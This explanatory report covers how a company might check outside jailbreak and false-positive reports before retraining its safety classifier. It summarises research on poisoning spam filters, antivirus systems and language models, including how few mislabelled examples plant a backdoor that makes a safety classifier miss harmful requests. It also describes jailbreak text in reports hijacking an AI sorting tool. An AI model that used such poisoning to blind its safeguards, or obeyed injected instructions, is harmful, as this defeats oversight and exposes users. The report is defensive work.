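The rules would also need to cover deliberate blocks. Anthropic's list of benign cybersecurity uses, which includes debugging and log analysis, would make a good starting scope, but Anthropic knowingly blocks some of those uses as a safety margin. If Tarnbrook has a similar margin, it could refuse to pay for reports of those blocks but still record them and publish the total. Without that published total, it could exclude any embarrassing false positive by calling it intentional.

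Such a bounty would also need different participants. In 2025, Anthropic invited experienced testers and people skilled at jailbreaks, who may not know what a nurse or a chemistry teacher usually asks a chatbot. Tarnbrook would have to advertise through professional associations and schools, and accept claims from people unfamiliar with HackerOne.

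## How false reports can corrupt a classifier

A dishonest reporter could exploit other channels besides a bounty for false positives, and the damage depends on what the reporter wants the classifier to do. No priority reporter is publicly known to have deliberately corrupted an AI company's safety classifier, so the evidence comes from spam filters, antivirus software and laboratory experiments.

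### What a dishonest reporter might want

A reporter might want the classifier to block harmless material of every kind. A rival chatbot company would gain from this, but people who want harmful answers could gain even more. A company whose classifier blocks too much will probably raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through. The company should notice the attack quickly, because refusals of ordinary requests would jump. A routine test before release might also catch the problem.

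Blocking one subject, name or competitor is much harder to notice. The attacker might be a business rival, an official who dislikes a topic, or someone seeking revenge. Suppose one request in 20,000 mentions a small software firm, and the classifier starts blocking all of them. The overall refusal rate would rise by 0.005 percentage points, for example from the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers to 0.055%. For a service that gets a million requests a day, that is 50 more refusals a day. Tarnbrook would probably learn of it from the firm or its customers, if they worked out what was happening.

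A reporter might also want the classifier to miss harmful material, either to obtain it or to sell a way of obtaining it. The company may not notice, since people who get the harmful answer they wanted don't complain. The first sign might be a police enquiry or a jailbreak report from someone else. Complaints about false positives are the obvious route for this attack, though not the only one, so Tarnbrook should check them at least as carefully as reports of missed harm.

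### Spam filters

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the first two goals on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns a score for each word from mail labelled as spam or legitimate, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. The team imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everything its staff receive. The attacker could send mail to the staff but could not control how it was labelled, and all of it went into training as spam.

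The broad attack used spam containing so many ordinary words that the filter began to treat those words as suspicious. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this 1% share understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

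The narrow attack aimed at a single future email. For example, a contractor might want to stop a customer from seeing competing bids. When the attacker sent 100 messages to an initial inbox of 5,000 and correctly guessed half of the target email's words, the filter misclassified that email 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

The team also tried screening out messages that made the filter less accurate on a small test set. In a preliminary trial, this caught every message from the broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because the targeted email had not yet arrived and so wasn't in the test set. Tarnbrook would have the same problem with the small software firm if no test question mentioned the firm's name.

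All of the attack messages really were spam, so a reviewer who checked only their labels would have approved them.

Spammers later attacked a much larger filter in the opposite direction. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail, hoping that Gmail would learn to let more of it through. The attempts are good evidence that people will try this against a filter in everyday use. We can't judge from them how likely it is to work, because Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say whether any attempt succeeded. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so misleading one part may not have been enough.

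Bursztein also found people using feedback against others. A black-market post explained how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and in 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. But he warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it, because Google had seen attackers artificially promote legitimate content to get its owner penalised. If Tarnbrook receives false reports that favour its rights-holder group, it should consider whether somebody is impersonating the group before suspending the group.

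### Antivirus companies and shared samples

Antivirus companies are a closer parallel to priority reporters because they relied on one another as experts. No company could easily examine every new file itself, so they exchanged suspicious files and used VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many companies' scanners and shares the results. Magazine tests also encouraged companies to copy one another's verdicts. The tests often used huge collections of files that nobody had fully checked, so a company that correctly left a harmless file alone could look worse than rivals that flagged it.

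In 2009 a German computer magazine asked the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for a harmless file, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it as malicious. Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files, falsely marking ten of them as malicious. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

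The post concedes that some of the false alarms probably came from other companies' own overcautious rules, and that other companies' verdicts sometimes influenced Kaspersky. It gives no result for the ten unmarked files, which would have helped to show how much was copying. ESET, a rival whose scanner flagged none of the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two. So false verdicts did spread, though less uniformly than "up to 14" suggests. In a joint reply, *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and Harley of ESET agreed that tests should use smaller sets of properly checked files.

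Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, got a similar result without flagging any clean files itself. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports that Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did a week later. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, concluded that a company that analyses each file itself "will never be fooled like this".

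That was too optimistic. In March 2013 Microsoft's customers began calling to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Someone had added malicious code to a copy of a legitimate file. Microsoft correctly judged the copy malicious, but its program then quarantined the original too because the two looked so similar. Checking the altered copy more carefully would only have confirmed that it was malicious. As with SpamBayes, the label was correct but the software generalized from it incorrectly.

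Batchelder's team later found thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG said waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the underlying weakness was that "our systems were based on trust".

In August 2015, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most heavily from 2009 to 2013. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described its 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public, and said it had been a victim itself in 2012.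 When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails that seemed relevant, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they might not be genuine.

The allegation remains unproven. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer attack, and Sharov, a competitor with little reason to protect Kaspersky, doubted the story. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, but according to Kaspersky, the culprit was still unknown in 2015. Even technically skilled companies that share data may never find out who sent them bad examples.

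The industry did become more careful. AVG said its waves stopped after it added special filters and improved its detection engine, and by 2015 security executives considered false positives much less of a problem. In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring scanning companies to contribute their own scanner to its public service if they wanted to receive others' results (VirusTotal, 2016). New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews. These rules made it harder for companies to copy others' results without contributing, but they would not have stopped an altered printer file.

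### Chatbots retrained on user votes

Some AI companies retrain their chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one malicious user could exploit this. The simulated user could choose what to ask and how to vote, but could not write the chatbot's answers. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the result.

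In one experiment, the user tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose the false statement in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. In another experiment, the user promoted false financial news. About 100 malicious examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and even when the team added 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company monitoring only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

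The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the false news, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions. With a different training method, the multiple-choice effect was only about 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They couldn't test any filters commercial companies apply to feedback.

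A safety classifier is a different kind of model, but its task is more like the multiple-choice test than the open-ended one, because it picks between "harmful" and "harmless". The stronger results are therefore probably more relevant to Tarnbrook.

### How many bad examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few bad examples can corrupt a model even when its training set is large. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to give each a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The behaviour here was writing gibberish.

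In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which companies teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed varied.

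The number of malicious examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to make a small model secretly misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 malicious examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

General damage seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text after training on partly corrupted text. They found approximately

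Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in a standard measure of prediction error, ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both C and a rose with model size, so the larger models deteriorated more steeply as the share grew. Adding clean data lowers ε and therefore helps. If classifiers behave similarly, a large training set would protect Tarnbrook fairly well against a reporter who wants to make the classifier worse at everything, but poorly against one who wants a single hidden blind spot.

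In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for such blind spots in safety classifiers themselves. They trained classifiers for biological harms on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and about 32 mislabelled examples were enough to install a backdoor at all three sizes. They also trained a classifier on data from one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 mislabelled examples, it missed 67 of 100 harmful test requests containing the trigger, and with 128 it missed all 100. They ran each test on Anthropic's data only once.

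| Study | Hidden or false behaviour | Bad examples that were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Writing gibberish | 250, but not 100 |
| *SilentCall* | Misusing software tools | About 1,000, never fewer than 750 |
| Hillel and colleagues | Choosing false financial news | About 100 |
| Bowers and colleagues | Missing harmful requests | 32 to 128 |

The backdoors had little effect on the internal classifier's scores against ordinary jailbreaks, so Bowers and colleagues think a company might have released the classifier. Human testers could have found problems that the fixed test sets didn't reveal. The study assumes that the attacker is an insider who can add training examples and choose their labels. An outside reporter could do the same only if the company used the reporter's labels without checking them.

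Finding a backdoor afterwards is difficult. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models, including some that learned to label harmful prompts "safe", then searched for the triggers with full access to the models but not to the training data. Testing about 24,000 candidates one at a time found the right trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the team had put it on the list. Three methods that were not given the trigger never found it. Some of the poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could at least warn a company that something was wrong.

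### Why fast learning increases the risk

The Rapid Response method lets a classifier learn quickly from a single transcript, because the classifier can learn from the variants what different versions of a jailbreak have in common. But if the original report is misleading, the variants repeat the misleading part, and the classifier can generalise from a false pattern as readily as from a true one.

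Suppose Tarnbrook has 100,000 training examples and accepts 20 jailbreak reports, one of which is dishonest. If it adds the reports as they are, the dishonest one makes up

1 / 100,020 ≈ 0.001%

of the data. If it expands each report into 1,000 variants, the dishonest reporter's share becomes

1,000 / 120,000 ≈ 0.83%

which is over 800 times as large. The increase in the count may matter even more. A single bad example is well below every number in the table, while 1,000 is around the highest of them. A thousand variants of one report are probably less effective than a thousand independent examples, but nobody should rely on that for protection.

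*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that tainted reports making up 1% of a classifier's training data could make it block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. Screening caught most, but not all, of the tainted reports.

Tarnbrook could instead rewrite its rules and generate examples from them. This would keep the reporter's own words out of the training data, but a reporter could still persuade staff to adopt a bad rule. It is also slower. Anthropic took about two months to narrow its biology rules for Fable 5, and many people could use a jailbreak that kept working for that long.

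Tarnbrook can reduce this conflict by separating blocking from training. A narrow, temporary block gives staff time to decide what the classifier should learn. The block won't stop new versions of the jailbreak, so attackers who adapt quickly will still get through while staff are checking. Hiring more reviewers can shorten this delay but not remove it. Capping each reporter's influence also helps, though the classifier then learns less from the most productive honest reporters.

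### Reporters with something to lose

Most of the attackers in these experiments were anonymous or imaginary, and they risked nothing. Tarnbrook knows who runs its hotline, and the hotline would lose its status and probably its reputation if it fabricated reports. For a reporter who cares only about the outcome, cheating pays when

G > q × L

where G is the gain from a successful lie, L is the loss from being caught and q is the chance of being caught. If Tarnbrook would catch one lie in 20, the loss has to be at least 20 times the gain to deter the reporter. That is easily true of a child-protection hotline, which has almost nothing to gain. It may not be true of a company that could make a competitor's name disappear from a popular chatbot, especially since Tarnbrook is least likely to notice that kind of attack.

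The calculation also treats each organisation as one person. An employee with a grudge may not care what happens to the hotline, and someone who has taken over its account risks even less. Both would benefit from the trust the hotline has earned.

That trust makes each false report more dangerous. Gmail's spammers had to send reports in bulk because each one had little influence. Kaspersky needed to mark only ten files because other companies respected its judgement. Vetting should make false reports rarer, but it also makes staff less likely to question those they receive.

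Without expansion, most of Tarnbrook's reporters are limited by how few reports they send. The government tester sends six a month and would need more than five months to send 32. The hotline would need most of a month. The rights-holder group, which sends 900 a month, would need just over a day. Once Tarnbrook expands each report into hundreds of variants, this difference largely disappears, and a single report from any of them might be enough.

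Honest mistakes are probably a more common danger than lies from reporters like these. Each mistake usually does less damage than a lie, because mistakes push the classifier in different directions and partly cancel out. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the malicious votes in their experiment were so effective because they all pushed the model the same way. But an honest reporter can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the hotline's staff misread a harmless slang word as a code for abuse material and report every conversation that contains it. The classifier would learn to block teenagers who use the word, just as if the hotline had meant to silence them.

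## Checking a report before it is used in training

When a report arrives, Tarnbrook's staff don't yet know whether it is accurate, mistaken or dishonest. The same checks have to work for all three, because a report that misreads a slang word can look identical to one that deliberately lies.

The best public trial of such checks took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants filed 200 reports in two days about OLMo, an open language model, and WildGuard, its safety classifier. The reviewers started with checks that took little effort and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reporter had shown one instance of a known kind of failure instead of a pattern. Tarnbrook receives 1,066 priority reports a month and would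 have to work in much the same way.

### From the inbox to the training data

Intake staff first give the report a case number. In a separate file that the reviewers can't open, they record who sent it, for which client, how the reporter found the conversation, and whether anyone involved would gain from a change to the classifier. If the report is anonymous, most of this file will be blank. Staff can still check the report's evidence, but they should ask for more of it because they can't spot a conflict of interest.

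Next they confirm that the conversation took place on Tarnbrook's system. The reporter supplies a session identifier, and staff use it to retrieve the whole exchange from the logs, along with the chatbot version, the classifier version and the classifier's score. The DEF CON organisers logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not mislead reviewers by submitting only the failures. In several cases, spot checks showed that the reporter's own data contradicted the report. Anthropic requires participants in its security bounty to open their test accounts with a dedicated HackerOne email address, partly to help it confirm their reports.

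Logs may not be kept for long, so Tarnbrook's staff should copy the relevant log as soon as they open a case. According to SC Media, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for Fable 5 for 30 days, so a report about a two-month-old conversation would presumably arrive too late for this check. A matching log proves only that the words passed through the system. A reporter can stage a conversation, much as somebody built genuinely malicious files to make antivirus programs quarantine good ones.

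Staff then reproduce the failure. They replay the logged exchange through the classifier, which should give almost the same score every time. They also put the request to the chatbot in new conversations, because its answers vary and the classifier may catch some versions but miss others. If the failure occurs in a tenth of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

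which is 41% for five attempts and 88% for 20. Five attempts without a failure are therefore no reason to call the reporter a liar. Staff should record the count (say, 3 failures in 20) and keep old versions of the classifier, since an update may have removed the flaw before anyone looked at the report.

Two reviewers now label the case separately, using the written policy. They see the exchange, but not the reporter's name, the reporter's argument or each other's answer. Staff mix in ordinary conversations so that the reviewers don't assume every case is a failure. This blinding is imperfect, because a government tester's polished transcripts are easy to recognise. It can also hide something the reviewers need, such as a hotline's explanation of a code word. Intake staff can pass on the explanation without saying where it came from, but they should first look for independent evidence that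 it is correct. Otherwise, if the hotline is wrong, both reviewers will make the same mistake and comparing their labels won't reveal it.

The report stays in quarantine, a store that the training software cannot read, until someone clears it. A "pending" tag in the main training folder would not be enough, because an engineer in a hurry could overlook it. The person who releases the report should have had no part in intake. Every variant that Tarnbrook generates from the report should carry the report's case number.

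### Four findings that look alike

Suppose four people each write to Tarnbrook, "Your chatbot helped a child plan a three-day fast." Staff might find four different things.

| What staff find | Kind of finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids this, but the classifier scored the exchange as harmless | Classifier error | Consider retraining |
| The policy forbids this and the classifier flagged it, but the chatbot answered anyway | Model error | Repair the chatbot or its connection to the classifier |
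| The policy covers eating disorders but doesn't mention religious fasting | Policy gap | Write a rule |
| The policy allows advice on religious fasting at any age, and the reporter objects | Policy disagreement | Pass the objection to the policy staff |

Reviewers can identify the problem behind a report by first checking whether the policy settles the case. If it doesn't, they have found a policy gap. Otherwise, they compare the classifier's logged decision with the policy, and a mismatch is a classifier error. If the two match but the user still got an answer that the policy forbids, the chatbot or the software around it is at fault. If everything worked as the policy requires, the reporter disagrees with the policy.

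Retraining requires a correct label, and the label comes from the policy. With a classifier error, the classifier's answer contradicts the policy, so training on the example can help correct it. With a model error, the classifier's answer was already right. With a policy gap, there is no right answer yet, so whoever labels the example is making policy without telling anyone. With a disagreement, the only label that would satisfy the reporter contradicts the policy.

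Two of these confusions arose at DEF CON. When WildGuard flagged a request, the organisers' system did not block the answer but instructed OLMo to refuse. OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Retraining WildGuard on those requests would not have helped, because it had already flagged them. A participant also showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that OLMo's documentation seemed to support this use. The reviewers rewrote the documentation to exclude legal advice.

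Even a real classifier error may not justify retraining, because a single miss may be one Tarnbrook already accepted when it chose the threshold. Staff should try related wordings before deciding whether to retrain. They should send findings that belong elsewhere to a team that can act on them, as OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams do when they pass reports to each other.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction among the evaluator's own findings. It reserves the term "security vulnerabilities" for reproducible problems that are widely considered undesirable and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify, but most of the problems Transluce finds in models' behaviour and safeguards count as "behavioral flaws". Transluce uses this distinction to decide when to warn a developer before publishing, but the distinction also suggests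 that Tarnbrook shouldn't expect most reports to be simple cases for retraining.

The Amazon report on Fable 5 probably contained more than one kind of finding. Anthropic says its classifiers should block the automatic generation of exploits, so the exploit code in the report looks like a classifier error. The rest of the report concerned vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, so by Anthropic's standard it showed a minor error at most. The US government's objection to that standard was a disagreement about policy. Katie Moussouris, who works in security and says she was the only outside expert to read the report, didn't think it showed a jailbreak. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports that she said the supposed jailbreak was just the words "Fix this code." Outsiders could not have used Anthropic's detailed list of what the classifiers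 should block to sort the report's findings at the time, because Anthropic published the list only after training the new classifier.

Some labels also go out of date. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find Log4Shell, but every scanner detects it today, so the same behaviour now scores zero. Tarnbrook should date any label that depends on what other tools can do and review it later.

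### What a usable report contains

In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several dangerous answers and received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), which he wrote with Adam Gleave. Google wants reports made inside its products to include the model, the context and other metadata, according to SecurityWeek. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a particular answer. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for AI companies, so both writers have an interest in better channels, but anyone can check their claim by looking at the reporting forms.

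*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a standard template that Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed in 2025. A report names the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, identifies the policy it violates, and includes tags that help staff set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the reporter should also say how often the bad answer appears for relevant prompts. This would have helped at DEF CON, where many people submitted a single failure. The team took the fields from software security and existing databases of AI incidents. In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described plans for a prototype website and discussions with partners about piloting a central clearing house.

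The website became FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most systems recorded only the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the location and how the person had reached the model (for example, through an app or another company's product).

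To balance companies' desire for more detail with reporters' desire for shorter forms, FLARE-AI requires six fields, includes up to 30 in all and hides irrelevant ones. Reporters can add a session identifier, steps for reproducing the flaw, their connection to the system and whether the finding is already public. Contact details are optional, which protects people who fear retaliation but makes their claims harder to verify.

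Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team fixed both. This shows that experts could use and improve the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or helps companies process them faster.

AI companies have helped with FLARE-AI more than they have adopted it. The experts consulted included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some organisations have committed to receiving its reports. But at the tool's launch on 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few unnamed organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing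 to engage. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a competing system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

Tarnbrook could copy most of FLARE-AI's fields, but its hotline would need a separate way to report. FLARE-AI turns away reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs people to the authorities, because possessing the evidence can be illegal. The hotline could send a session identifier instead of the material. Staff could then run the logged request through the classifier without letting the chatbot answer it, under rules agreed with Tarnbrook's lawyers.

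The form is also poorly suited to reporting false positives. Its first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A nurse whose question about medicine doses was blocked might well answer no to all three. Tarnbrook should add a plain field for what the reporter expected to happen, an idea academics raised during the FLARE-AI consultation.

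### AI tools that read reports

Tarnbrook will want an AI system to sort and summarise the thousands of reports it gets each month. But a jailbreak report contains text written to make an AI system ignore its instructions, and the sorting system may follow that text instead of summarising it. This can happen even when the reporter is honest, because the jailbreak in the report is real.

Tarnbrook should therefore treat every report, including its attachments and links, as untrusted data, no matter who sent it. The AI system that reads reports should have no access to training data, other cases, email or the internet. It should return only a few fixed fields, such as subject and language, and ordinary software should reject anything else. The AI system may suggest a place in the queue, but only a person should close a case, set a label or release a report from quarantine. Reviewers should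 read the original exchange, not the AI system's summary.

Staff should also check a random sample of the sorting model's decisions, including reports it put at the bottom of the queue. The same precautions apply to a model that expands a jailbreak into training variants, and its output should go back into quarantine until someone has checked a sample. These precautions matter even more for shared tools like FLARE-AI, which produces machine-readable reports so that one submission can reach many organisations' systems.

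### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose Tarnbrook's two reviewers label 200 reported exchanges as harmful or harmless under the policy, and they agree on 170. That is 85% agreement, but two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often. Assume they used the labels this often:

| | B says harmful | B says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A says harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
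| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

If they had chosen at random but kept these totals, the expected agreement would be

(0.60 × 0.55) + (0.40 × 0.45) = 0.51

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

(0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.69 is reasonably good.

Kappa depends heavily on how often reviewers use each label. If each reviewer had called 180 of the 200 exchanges harmful, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17. The reviewers would have agreed that an exchange was harmless just five times and disagreed on 30 others. Priority reporters mostly send real failures, so Tarnbrook could easily get numbers like these and not notice that its reviewers can't recognise a harmless case. Mixing in ordinary conversations makes this problem easier to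 detect.

The 30 disputed cases stay in quarantine while a third reviewer, a subject expert, labels them without seeing the earlier answers. This reviewer also records why the first two probably disagreed, because a majority vote alone wouldn't show the reason. Perhaps 10 of the disagreements came from careless errors, which staff can correct. Another 7 might come from missing context that intake staff can find in the logs or request from the reporter. Another 11 might be policy gaps, caused by an unclear rule. The policy staff have to rewrite that rule before anyone relabels those cases and any agreed cases that the new wording affects. The last 2 may stay ambiguous, and Tarnbrook should leave them out of training.

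The 30 disputed cases are worth keeping, even though discarding them would be easier, because disputed cases tend to lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where the classifier most needs good examples. Some of the 170 agreed cases may also be wrong because both reviewers share a misunderstanding, so an expert should check a sample of those too.

Finding that expert can be difficult. At DEF CON, whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it or on the laws and customs of the user's country, and the reviewers had to consult legal specialists. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it. This would be a harsh solution for Tarnbrook, since people would lose access to a whole subject just because the company hadn't hired an expert in it.

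### Urgent reports

All these checks might take five days. Suppose people are using a reported jailbreak 40 times a day, and a two-hour check of the logs and a few attempts to reproduce it are enough to be right nine times in ten. A temporary block after the quick check would prevent, on average, about

0.9 × 40 × 5 = 180

harmful answers during the full review. If the block also stops 300 harmless requests a day, it costs 1,500 of them over the same period. Acting early is then worthwhile if one harmful answer is more than about eight times as bad as one wrongly blocked request. That is clearly true of instructions for a chemical weapon and clearly false of song lyrics.

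Anthropic plans to confirm the severity of even the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, before it begins preliminary mitigations. Tarnbrook should also decide for itself whether a report is urgent before acting on it, because otherwise the rights-holder group may mark every report "urgent". Any temporary measure should expire on a fixed date unless the full review supports it, and the report should stay in quarantine throughout.

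## Limiting how far one reporter can change the classifier

Some wrong reports will get through every check, so Tarnbrook must also limit how far any one reporter can change the classifier. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, but mostly with medical records, product ratings and pictures. No AI company has reported using their methods on outside reports that train a safety classifier. Even for the people they pay to rate chatbot answers, companies' technical reports often give only part of their reasoning, or none, for how they choose raters and combine ratings, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

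### Shares and caps

The simplest limit applies to the amount of training data. A reporter's share of it is

share = (reports × variants per report) / all training examples

If Tarnbrook makes 50 variants of each of the hotline's 40 reports and trains on 100,000 examples in total, the hotline's share is

(40 × 50) / 100,000 = 2%

A cap of 0.2% would leave the hotline 200 examples, or 5 variants per report.

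The cap has to cover the whole training set. If it covered only each month's new examples, the hotline could add 200 a month, or 2,400 in a year. Even a cap on the whole set protects less well against a targeted lie than against a general skew, because the number of bad examples needed to plant a hidden blind spot hardly changes with the size of the set. A percentage cap allows more examples as the set grows, so 0.2% of a million examples is 2,000. Even 200 is well above the 32 that were enough for Bowers and colleagues, and Tarnbrook would have to use less than one example per report to get below 32.

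A reporter that supplies a small share of all the examples can also supply most of those on one subject. If 2,500 of the 100,000 examples concern child abuse and 2,000 of those come from the hotline, the hotline supplies 2% of the whole set but 80% of the child abuse examples. With the cap, it would supply 200 of 700 child abuse examples, or 29%.

That apparent improvement leaves the classifier with 700 examples to learn from instead of 2,500, and the hotline is Tarnbrook's only expert source on this subject. In the Rapid Response experiments, using the full set of variants stopped far more attacks than repeating the observed jailbreaks did. Five variants per report would presumably fall somewhere in between. Tarnbrook would miss more abuse in order to guard against an organisation that has almost nothing to gain by lying.

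Tarnbrook could keep all 2,000 examples and give each a tenth of the usual weight in training. Together they would count as much as 200 ordinary examples, while preserving their variety. This probably protects less well than deleting 1,800 of them. If a rare phrase appears only in the hotline's examples, nothing else in the data contradicts them, and the classifier may learn to associate the phrase with their label even at a low weight.

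It would be better to apply the cap only to claims that no one outside the hotline has confirmed. If another country's hotline or a retained expert confirmed a report, Tarnbrook could use as many variants as it needs. Confirmation from a second hotline trained by the first would not add much. At half an hour per report, checking 40 reports a month would take an expert 20 hours, which a company with a popular chatbot can afford.

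### Weighting by record

Tarnbrook might prefer to give accurate reporters more influence. It would start from reporter precision, but a raw percentage favours lucky newcomers. A reporter with 3 correct reports out of 3 scores 100%, ahead of one with 97 out of 100.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about what a reporter is like before any evidence arrives. Tarnbrook could credit everyone with ten imaginary reports, eight of them correct:

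estimated precision = (correct reports + 8) / (checked reports + 10)

The newcomer now gets 11/13, or 0.85, and the experienced reporter gets 105/110, or 0.95. The ratio of 8 to 2 should match how newly admitted reporters usually perform. The total of ten controls how quickly a reporter's own record outweighs the starting counts. A newcomer with 20 correct reports out of 20 would already be at 0.93.

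Using 0.85 and 0.95 directly as weights would treat the two reporters as nearly equal, although the first is expected to be wrong three times as often. If reporters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a yes-or-no vote is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives about 1.7 and 2.9.

Weighting can also change the policy unintentionally. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who rated the harmfulness of content more consistently also tended to give higher harm ratings. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and raised average ratings. It is not yet known whether this makes the resulting models better. If Tarnbrook weights its reviewers by consistency, it may end up with a stricter classifier without having decided to, so staff should count how many labels each change of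 weights flips, and in which direction.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All this assumes that Tarnbrook can check reports against a correct answer. Often it has only several people's opinions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where observers disagree and nobody can look up the truth. Their method estimates the truth and each person's accuracy together:

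1. Guess the label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's answers with the guesses, and estimate how often that person calls a harmful case harmless and the reverse.
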